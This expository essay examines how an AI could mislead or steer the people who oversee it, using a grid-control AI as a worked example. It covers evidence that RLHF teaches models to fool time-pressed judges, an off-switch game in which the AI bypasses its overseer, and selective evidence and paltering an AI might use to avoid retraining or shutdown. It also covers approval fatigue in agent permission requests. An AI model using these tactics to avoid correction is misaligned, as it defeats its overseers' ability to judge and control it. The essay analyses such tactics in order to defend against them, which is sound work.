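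Later work on language models adds time pressure. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to earn human approval. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the answers more convincing to these judges but no more often correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24% on questions about a long text and 18% on programming tasks. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but the judges had too little time to check everything, and training favoured answers whose faults lay where they didn't look. A supervisor who always stops reading after the first page could similarly train her AI to leave its faults on later pages.

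### When a little communication makes the AI defer less

Garber, Subramani and colleagues show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that these problems can persist even when the AI wants exactly what its overseer wants. In an earlier model, the off-switch game, an AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. If the human is rational and knows everything the AI knows, the AI never has a reason to bypass her. Garber and colleagues keep the shared goals and the rational human, but give each player some information that the other lacks.

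In their main example, an AI has written code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
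|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agree on version 2.0, where the average is +2. The overall average is then 1. The pair does better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code then averages 1, and new code averages 2.5 because the user blocks the crash on version 1.0, which raises the overall average to 7/4. So under the best joint plan, the AI bypasses a rational user half the time, although both want the same thing.

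If the AI could tell her which code it had written, it could ask every time and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, at least one optimal plan has it always defer. But they also prove that if the AI still can't communicate everything, giving it a few more messages can make it defer less.

In an invented example, an AI wants to restart a power-grid substation. It knows which of three faults has occurred, and its supervisor knows whether the repair crew is in the north, in the south or inside the substation. All nine combinations of fault and crew location are equally likely, and not restarting is worth 0.

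| Payoff from restarting | Crew in the north | Crew in the south | Crew inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault A** | +8 | −6 | −20 |
| **Fault B** | −6 | +8 | −20 |
| **Fault C** | +6 | +6 | −5 |

If the AI can only ask "May I restart?", its best plan is to ask every time. The supervisor agrees unless the crew is inside, and the payoffs over the nine combinations add up to 16. If the AI can also show a red or blue light when it asks, its best plan is to show red for fault A and blue for fault B, so that the supervisor can give the right answer to each, and to restart without asking after fault C. The total rises to 23. If the AI asked about fault C as well, it would have to reuse one of the lights, and the total would be only 22. With a third light, it would again ask every time, for a total of 28.

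The two lights improve the average result, but they also lead the AI to restart the substation after fault C even when the crew is inside. This is acceptable if the payoffs are accurate, but Garber and colleagues note that payoff functions often leave out some of what people want. If −5 understates how bad it is to endanger the crew, the supervisor no longer has a chance to object.

Giving the human better information can have the same effect. In a variant of the file example, the AI always asks when the user knows only the first digit of her version number, but stops asking about one kind of code once she knows the whole number. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who infers nothing from the AI's asking. Knowing more can lower her payoff, so even an AI that shares her goals could have a reason to keep her less informed.

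These results describe perfect play in a single round, with no penalty for asking. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases occur in the real world. Still, the company can't assume that every time the AI informs its supervisor better, it will also leave more decisions to her.

### Whoever writes the summary

The supervisor can't use the whole log, so someone has to shorten it, and whoever shortens it decides what she won't see. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI systems that rank and format people's options can make some futures look realistic and others harder to notice before anyone chooses. Ji mainly discusses careers and other life decisions, but an incident report can have a similar effect. If the report ends with a choice between repairing the power line and replacing it, the supervisor may never consider retraining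 the AI.

The company could reduce this power by dividing the log among 100 readers, human or AI, with 400 entries each. Each reader would need about 67 minutes. If each passes on the four entries that look most important, no single reader controls what the supervisor sees. She receives 400 entries and needs about another 67 minutes to read them.

But an entry can look routine until someone reads it next to another. A reader who sees that a technician recalibrated a temperature sensor has no reason to pass that on unless he knows that the AI later overrode the sensor's alarm. A second round helps if the supervisor has learned of the override and thinks to ask all 100 readers for anything about that sensor.

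Wu and colleagues tried a related method in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries, so that people could check each step without reading the book. The results matched the quality of human-written summaries for only about 5% of books. Models have improved greatly since then, but it is still hard to know early on which details will matter later.

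Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a different aid in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. The three researchers hoped that a lie would be easier to refute than to defend. If one system blames the storm, the other can point to entry 31,207, and the supervisor has to read that entry instead of 40,000.

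The evidence for debate is encouraging when the debaters have read something the judge has not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues used weaker models as judges. Debate led to better results than a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for a right or a wrong answer. It also did better than letting the judge answer alone when the judge lacked the text, but the results were mixed on tasks without that gap.

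The supervisor lacks the text, which makes her a good candidate for debate. However, the story questions had known answers that a short quotation could often support. A dishonest debater can instead offer a long argument containing an error that the honest debater can't find in reasonable time. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) designed a form of debate to address this problem. They prove that an honest debater can win without vastly more computation than its opponent, but only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their steps.

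Debate also gives the supervisor only facts that at least one debater knows and has a reason to mention, so she still has to call the contractor, though the debate can show her what to ask.

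## Evidence from laws that require disclosure

Many laws try to improve people's decisions by making the better-informed side disclose facts. Lenders must state the cost of a loan, doctors must describe the risks of an operation, and websites that collect personal data must publish privacy policies. These laws require only disclosure, whereas the full-information test is about the decision that follows. But a company applying the test to an AI will probably start with a disclosure rule, because it is easy to check whether the AI mentioned the alarm override in its report. Decades of experience with disclosure laws give some idea of how often supplying a fact leads to a better decision.

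### Reading, understanding and using

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure seldom works. They made their case in an article, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), and then in a book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*. Introducing the book, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

In their view, too much has to go right for disclosure to work. Lawmakers must pick the right facts, the company or doctor must present them clearly, and the recipient must read them, understand them and use them well. Modest losses at each step compound. If the grid supervisor read 80% of the warnings she received, understood 80% of the ones she read, and acted sensibly on 80% of those she understood, only about half of the warnings would do any good.

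In practice the losses can be much larger. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. Finding the terms took very little effort, so Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was reading and understanding them. In the 2009 version of their paper, they set out to test a common defence of fine print, that a minority of careful buyers can force sellers to offer everyone decent terms. Readers were a very small minority of the shoppers they tracked. Other researchers have found more readers, and the UK's Behavioural Insights Team reports estimates that between under 1% and roughly 20% of people open terms and privacy policies.

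Patients do better, perhaps because someone usually talks to them. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of people who had formally consented to take part in clinical trials. About three quarters understood that they could leave the trial at any time. Only about half understood that their treatment would be chosen at random, and 55% could name at least one risk. A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone understands what they agreed to.

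Reading a disclosure may not change what people decide. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that displaying a software licence more prominently barely increased the number of people who read it. The few who did were just as likely to buy the product when the terms heavily favoured the seller. They may have understood the terms but reasonably expected never to end up in a dispute with the software company.

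Evidence on whether shorter, clearer disclosures inform people better is mixed. *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested privacy notices that followed recommended practices, and warning boxes that pointed out the least expected terms. None of the techniques made people better informed or changed their behaviour. Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that such notices were useless. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he and Chilton circulated a draft of the paper before collecting their data because they worried that readers would distrust a result the two of them had expected. This was one experiment on one kind of notice, and the Behavioural Insights Team cites other research in which better presentation improved comprehension.

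Even good disclosures compete for people's attention. Bubb's *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, retells the book's story of a man who reads every disclosure he meets in a day. He pauses the television to read the fine print in a commercial, and then finds it tedious to read the disclosures at breakfast. Each mandate might look reasonable to lawmakers, but nobody added up the time it takes to read all the disclosures. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers keep passing mandates because they are popular and seem cheap. A mandate can also do harm if it replaces a rule that would have protected people who don't read disclosures.

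A grid company could easily repeat this mistake. After each outage, a manager might add one more item that the AI must report, and nobody would ever remove one. By the tenth outage the report would be too long to read, even though each item addressed a real problem when it was added.

### When the adviser admits a bias

A warning about the source of a report may seem more promising than another fact, because it is short and applies to the whole report. In the grid case, the company could require the AI to begin its report by stating that it might benefit from staying in operation.

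Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this kind of warning in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Some participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Others, who could examine the jar more closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. When advisers earned more for high estimates, only some of the estimators were told about this conflict of interest.

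Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $24. Their listeners' average estimates were about $14, $17 and $18. So disclosure raised the biased advice by about $4, and listeners who were warned did not discount it enough to make up for the increase. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers exaggerated more because they may have expected listeners to discount the advice, or may have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

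An AI wouldn't need to feel anything for the first of these to happen. If developers rewarded it whenever the supervisor kept it running, and supervisors routinely discounted its claims a little, training would favour larger claims. The coin experiment is a good reason not to rely on the warning, although it used students and small sums, so we can't infer from it how large this effect would be for an engineer reading an incident report.

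Disclosure can work better when it gives the adviser a reason to avoid a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept such a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to decline. The grid AI can't choose its rewards, but its developers can. If they have to tell the grid company that they trained the AI on its supervisors' approval, they may decide to train it differently, which would help the supervisor even if she never read the disclosure.

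### What separates the successes from the failures

Critics think Ben-Shahar and Schneider claim too much. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that they ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure might work and very often seems to. For years, the favourite example of disclosure working was restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began to make restaurants display their latest inspection grade, usually an A, B or C.

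Jin and Leslie studied the letter grades displayed in restaurant windows in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Inspection scores improved, and restaurants' revenue came to depend more on their hygiene. Jin and Leslie also reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses in Los Angeles, relative to the rest of California.

The fall in admissions is the best-known evidence that the grades prevented illness, but it is unreliable. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined it using more hospital data and corrected problems in the original method. They point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history struck Southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They also found the same apparent benefit in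 nearby counties that had not changed their grading. This does not refute the evidence that diners noticed the grades, but a disclosure can change people's choices without achieving its purpose.

Disclosure to investors succeeds in a different way, because it can help people who never read it. Few small investors read a company's full accounts before buying shares, but analysts and fund managers do, and their trading affects the price that everyone else pays. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) examines a US law that extended disclosure duties to large companies whose shares traded outside the main exchanges. The shares of the most affected companies gained about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. This suggests that investors valued the disclosures,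 but it doesn't show how many investors read them.

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil offer a general explanation of when targeted transparency works, meaning policies that make organisations publish specific facts to reduce a specific problem. In their account, such a policy works when the facts become part of how people already make a decision, and when the organisations notice the changed decisions and respond. Diners see the letter grade on a restaurant door when they are choosing where to eat, and can easily compare it with the grade next door. But by the time shoppers see a 20-page software licence, they have already chosen the software, and they can't negotiate the terms.

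| | Who reads it | What the reader can do | Who produces or checks the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software licence** | Almost nobody | Buy or not buy | The seller |
| **Restaurant grade** | Diners at the door | Eat next door | A county inspector |
| **Company accounts** | Analysts and fund managers | Buy or sell shares | The company, then an auditor |

The last column matters most for AI. Outsiders grade a restaurant's kitchen and audit a company's accounts, but the grid AI reports on its own conduct.

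### How people answer an AI's requests for permission

Consumer law is only an analogy, but there is now direct evidence about people who supervise AI. Many AI agents (systems that run commands, edit files or send messages) pause for the user's approval before certain actions. Each request for approval is a small disclosure, after which the user decides whether to stop the system.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one request in 100 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would still approve 99%.

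Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers each received, during a coding task, one request whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support making that check the default in its product. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain if people were reading each command with the same care.

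The command was on the screen, so the request would not have broken any rule against omitting facts. Yet it seems unlikely that most of these professionals would have knowingly approved it, and they had been shown the one fact they needed to refuse. The full-information test correctly identifies a problem here that a disclosure rule would miss.

Smaller studies point the same way:

- In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make them go away.
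- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. Some reports had both problems.
- *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, and not growing trust.

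The approval requests are part of the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most requests in real products consist of a raw command on a single line. A command that runs a script may look routine, but it doesn't show the user what the script will do.

Better requests seem to help, which is some evidence that disclosure can be fixed. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user lets the agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so only someone who knows what the agent did earlier can see the violation.

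Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request. The first briefly described the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third also added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
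|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The effect of the last step is less certain, because each group had only 20 people and the estimated difference is compatible with no effect. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, the organised version did no better than the log. Even with the best version, people let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests, in a setting where half the requests were harmful. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to be a bigger problem where violations are rare, as they normally are.

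Another remedy is to have people decide in advance, when they aren't in a hurry. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action, and allowed 40% of those seven. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things.

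The group that wrote rules, which were supposed to give people more control, blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them during the day. When the agent then asked about an action beyond its task, they said yes 67% of the time. Yan can't say exactly why. The comparison was also not fully randomised, because a later round of recruitment put people only into the group with rules. People in all the groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference in their ratings, so a supervisor's confidence is weak evidence that she is overseeing an AI well.

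### How an overseer differs from a consumer

The grid supervisor has much more reason to read than a software shopper does. Suppose that reading a licence takes half an hour and has a one in 1,000 chance of saving the shopper $100. Reading it is worth ten cents, so she is sensible to skip it. Five more minutes with the incident report are worth $1,000 if they have the same chance of preventing a $1 million mistake for the region. The supervisor also has technical training and can demand a clearer report, whereas a shopper who dislikes a licence can only decline the software.

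The consumer studies are probably too pessimistic about Friday's decision, because she makes one important choice, has several days for it, and knows that other people will examine it. Her position is more like that of an analyst reading a company's accounts. The figures from Claude Code partly fit this, since users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. However, people may reject a plan because they have thought of a better one, so the figures don't show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

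The same supervisor may have a second job that is much more like the testers'. If the AI asks her permission for every switching operation on the grid, she might answer 200 requests on an ordinary afternoon, nearly all of them harmless. Training didn't protect the professional testers from this, and being an engineer probably wouldn't protect her. The company would do better to send her fewer requests and have an automated check handle the clear cases, as long as the AI under review doesn't control the check. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

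Some evidence suggests that experienced users make this change on their own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often. They may have moved from checking everything to watching for signs of trouble. That is good oversight if the signs are visible, but in the grid case the AI's report is one of the main places she would look for them.

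Authority also counts for less if the system can work around it, whereas a shopper knows that not buying the software will settle the matter. *Let the Agent Do It?* quotes a practitioner who had refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach, and could no longer tell whether it respected the limit.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act contains disclosure duties written for this situation. They apply to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including some in critical infrastructure. The grid AI would probably qualify if it served as a safety component in the electricity supply.

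Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, covers what the provider of a system must tell the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", which is a difficult combination. Among other things, they must state:

- the system's purpose and its expected accuracy
- the known circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
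- how to interpret its output
- the measures for human oversight
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs.

Under Article 14 in the European Commission's text, the provider must supply the system in a way that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, bring the system to a halt in a safe state, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

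None of this applies yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas.

Article 14 goes further than most disclosure laws because it combines information with the power to act on it. If a grid company followed both articles, its supervisor would know in advance that the AI could override alarms, and she could stop it without blacking out the region. But the instructions only describe the system in general, and she also needs to know what it did on Monday. For that she depends on the duty to let her monitor the system and detect anomalies, which could mean anything from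 a searchable list of overrides to access to 40,000 entries.

The clause on automation bias is the weakest part of Article 14 if a provider treats it as a duty to warn, because the people in the coin experiment knew their advisers had a reason to mislead them and still followed the advice too closely. For one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The grid company could adopt the same rule for correction decisions without waiting for the law to require it.

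## Steering a decision by choosing which truths to tell

An AI can lead a supervisor to the decision that suits it by choosing which truths to include in an incident report, even if she reads, understands and checks every word. Selective disclosure means saying only true things, chosen for their effect on the hearer, as Armstrong's valet does with his photographs. Economists have shown that it can work even on a perfectly rational person who knows exactly what the speaker is doing.

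### A test that unsound systems can pass

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the just verdict. Both believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full result honestly. If he chooses the investigation that best serves his aim, the judge convicts 60% of the time. She is right to convict on the evidence, even though she knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that he designed the investigation to get convictions.

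The same arithmetic works for a correction decision. Suppose that after an unusually bad outage, the grid AI is only 30% likely to be sound. The supervisor wants to keep a sound AI and shut down an unsound one. She thinks the two mistakes equally bad, so she will keep it running if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. Without more evidence, she'll shut it down. The AI, whose training rewarded it for staying in operation, proposes a test and truthfully reports the result. It picks a test that every sound AI passes, but that three in seven unsound ones also pass. If the AI passes, the probability that it is sound is

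Pr(sound | pass) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

This is just enough for her to keep it running. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she breaks ties in the AI's favour. If slightly fewer unsound systems passed, there would be no tie to break.) The table compares what happens in 100 such outages with this test, with no test and with a perfect test.

| Evidence | Sound, kept | Unsound, kept | Sound, shut down | Unsound, shut down | Total kept |
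|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| The AI's chosen test | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| A perfect test | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 30 |

No other test would keep the AI running more often. A rational person's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average to her belief beforehand. Here she ends up at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in 40, which averages 30%. She keeps the AI running only when she is at least 50% confident that it is sound, so if she does this with probability *q*, her average belief is at least 0.5*q*. That average must be 0.3, so *q* can't exceed 0.6. More generally, if the AI is sound with probability *p* and she requires a probability of at least *t*, the AI can stay on at most *p*/*t* of the time.

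The company can therefore defend itself by demanding stronger evidence. If the supervisor required 90% confidence, the AI could stay on in at most a third of cases, and only about three of the 33 systems kept would be unsound. But when the available tests are poor, a supervisor with a high threshold would also shut down many sound systems.

The AI gains nothing from a test if the supervisor already intends to keep it running. More evidence could only change her mind, so its best plan is to provide none. A company watching for steering therefore has to look at the tests the AI didn't propose as well as the ones it did.

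In the model, the AI commits to a test before it knows the result and can't distort or hide what the test shows. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic where the law requires disclosure, or where researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. They also show that the outcome is the same when the sender can hide results, as long as the receiver knows which test was run and can verify what the sender says. An AI that already knows whether it is sound can't commit in this way, but no other form of communication would gain it more than such a commitment, on average, if the supervisor is rational. A real supervisor, who sometimes reasons badly, might leave it running more than 60% of the time.

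### Counting matches misses the steering

If the supervisor were fully informed, she would keep the 30 sound systems and shut down the other 70. With no test, she shuts down all 100 and gets 70 decisions right. With the AI's test she also gets 70 right, but her 30 errors are now unsound systems she keeps on rather than sound ones she shuts down. The AI's chance of staying on has risen from zero to 60%, and a company that only counted matches with the informed verdict would see no change.

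When the two mistakes carry unequal losses, the test can even increase the number of decisions that match the supervisor's informed verdict. In the audit example, the loss was 50 for leaving a faulty AI in charge and 20 for retraining a sound one. With those figures, the supervisor should keep the AI only if it is at least 5/7 likely to be sound. The AI's best test now passes all 30 sound systems and 12 unsound ones. Her decisions match her informed verdict in 88 cases, up from 70, but her total loss is still 600. Without the test she lost 30 × 20 by shutting down sound systems, and with it she loses 12 × 50 by keeping unsound ones. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which doesn't guarantee that free evidence will help.

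Applying the full-information test to each case separately gives a better answer. The AI's influence fails in the 30 cases where an unsound system stayed on and passes in the 30 where the AI was sound, although it chose the same test for the same reason in both. Nobody can tell these cases apart on Friday, because the test the AI chose failed to distinguish them. The company may learn the truth after the next outage.

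A better comparison is with the evidence the AI could have offered. If a perfect test was available at about the same price, the supervisor could have been right 100 times, and she was right 30 fewer times because of the AI's choice. This comparison evaluates the AI's policy for choosing evidence, so the company doesn't need to know whether the AI was sound on any particular Friday. But it does need someone who knows which tests were available. It would be simpler to have the supervisor or an outside engineer choose the test and have the AI only take it.

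### True observations that lead to a worse choice

The persuasion model assumes that the supervisor takes into account how the AI selects its evidence. If she doesn't, a few accurate observations can turn a good decision into a bad one. A commenter on an AI safety forum illustrated this with a learner choosing between two slot machines. We can restate the example as a choice between restricting the grid AI and retraining it.

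Suppose restricting an AI would bring a net benefit of 1/2, and retraining it would bring 2/3. Its supervisor overestimates both. She expects 1 from restriction and 2 from retraining, so she prefers retraining, which is in fact the better option. The AI would rather be restricted, so it sends her true reports of past retrainings, which had an average benefit of 2/3, and sends nothing about past restrictions.

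How quickly she changes her mind depends on how much weight she gives each report. If her initial estimate counts for as much as one report, then after *n* typical reports she expects retraining to bring

(2 + *n* × 2/3) / (1 + *n*).

After three reports, her estimate for retraining is exactly 1, equal to her estimate for restriction. After four it is about 0.93, and she switches to restriction, which is worse by 1/6. Yet her beliefs have become more accurate, because her error about retraining has fallen from 4/3 to about 0.27 and her error about restriction hasn't changed.

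So these reports would pass a standard that measured whether the AI had improved the supervisor's understanding of the world. They fail the full-information test, because she would have chosen retraining if she had known the facts about both options. A company could guard against this by requiring the AI to supply comparable evidence on every option the supervisor is considering. Had the AI sent four typical reports about each option, she would have expected 0.6 from restriction and 0.93 from retraining, and kept her original choice.

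She might also recover on her own if she could choose repeatedly, since she would learn from trying a few restrictions that they work less well than she thought. Overseers who retrain or replace a large system may not get many chances to learn this way.

### Misleading by telling the truth

A speaker can mislead without lying by choosing what to report, or by answering a question with a true statement that suggests a false answer. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call the second method paltering. It differs from a lie because the statement is true, and from omission because the speaker creates the false impression by saying something. If the AI overrode one alarm and the supervisor asks whether it overrode any, it could truthfully reply that it responded to every alarm within two seconds, since overriding an alarm is a response.

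Rogers and colleagues tested paltering in face-to-face negotiations. Eighty students each played the owner of land worth far more to a commercial developer than to a residential one. Trained assistants played buyers who secretly planned a commercial development. When the seller asked about their plans, some buyers told the truth, some falsely said they would build homes, and others paltered, for example by replying that they had only developed residential property before.

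| The buyer's answer | Sellers who then believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price the seller would accept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| A palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| A lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

Paltering distorted the sellers' beliefs nearly as much as lying did. The prices after paltering and after lying weren't statistically significantly different, though 80 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. The sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the truth. Then their trust in the palterers and the liars fell sharply, and they were much less willing to deal with either again.

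In another experiment, 550 people recruited online answered a buyer's question about the faults of a used car. Some could choose between the truth and a lie, and others between the truth and a palter (a true statement meant to mislead). When the alternative was a palter, 71% chose to mislead the buyer, compared with 55% when it was a lie, even though the palter was less likely to earn them a bonus. Participants also rated paltering as more ethical than lying. Penalizing an AI only for false statements would push it toward paltering too.

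In a survey from the same paper, 52% of 184 executives admitted to paltering in some or most of their negotiations. But one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other studies, which she denies. In *Living #49*, a Many Co-Authors page on who collected this paper's data, three of her four co-authors say she was involved only in the survey of executives, and the fourth says he doesn't know. The land and car experiments therefore look safer to rely on than the survey.

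Under the full-information test, a palter (a true statement meant to mislead) counts the same as a lie if both lead to the same wrong verdict. The company can catch either without the supervisor having to work out which sentence misled her. It can ask her what she believes after reading the report, such as whether the AI overrode an alarm, and compare her answer with the log.

### Order, timing and framing

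A report that includes every relevant fact can still steer a supervisor without changing her values. The order of the facts matters, for example, because a busy supervisor stops reading when she feels sure enough.

Suppose she begins with even odds on whether the AI is at fault, and will decide once she is 95% sure either way. The report contains six findings. Three of them each triple the odds that the AI is sound, and the other three each triple the odds that it is at fault, so all six together would leave her at even odds. If the report opens with the three favourable findings, the odds that the AI is sound rise to 27 to 1, or about 96%, and she stops reading and keeps it running. If the report opens with the other three, she becomes equally sure that the AI is at fault, stops reading, and retrains it. The company could prevent this by alternating findings for and against the AI, or by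 asking her not to decide until she has finished the report.

Timing gives the AI a similar advantage. Imagine that engineers replay the outage in a simulator, and each replay is equally likely to go well or badly for the AI. After five replays, successes will outnumber failures half the time. But if the AI can stop the series as soon as successes are ahead, it can truthfully report more successes than failures about 69% of the time, since

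1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 11/16.

These are the chances of getting ahead for the first time on the first, third and fifth replays. Fixing the number of replays in advance removes the advantage. The AI can also use timing more crudely, by sending an accurate report ten minutes before the deadline, too late for the supervisor to call the contractor.

Framing means describing the same facts in different ways. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would certainly save 200 people and that the second had a one in three chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the first. Another group read that 400 people would certainly die under the first programme and that the second had a one in three chance of preventing any deaths. Only 22%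 chose the first, although the outcomes were the same. A grid AI could similarly describe a shutdown plan by the districts that keep their power or by the districts that lose it.

The full-information test handles framing less well than order or timing, because no fact is missing. If the supervisor would retrain the AI under one description and keep it as it is under another, her informed verdict is unclear until the test defines good reasoning. The test could sensibly require her to see both descriptions and realise that they are equivalent. If she still can't decide, the company should treat either option as an acceptable verdict, but it should not let the AI determine the verdict by choosing the description. Sometimes the order in which a person hears the facts also changes what she values, and then showing her both versions may not help.

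### What a sceptical supervisor can infer from silence

A reader who knows that the AI selects its facts can take this into account. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who may hide facts about his product but can't misstate them. If the buyer can tell that he is withholding something, she assumes the worst about it, so his best reply is to disclose everything.

Suppose each AI has a safety score from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely, and can show or hide it. If they all hid their scores, the supervisor would assume an average of 5.5, so any AI with a 6 or more would do better by showing its score. The hidden scores would then run from 1 to 5 and average 3, so AIs with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs too. This would continue until every AI with a score above 1 showed it, and the supervisor could conclude that a hidden score is a 1. Selfish AIs would end up revealing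 all their scores without a rule requiring it.

This argument removes the worry about selective disclosure only when several conditions hold, and the grid supervisor can't assume that they do.

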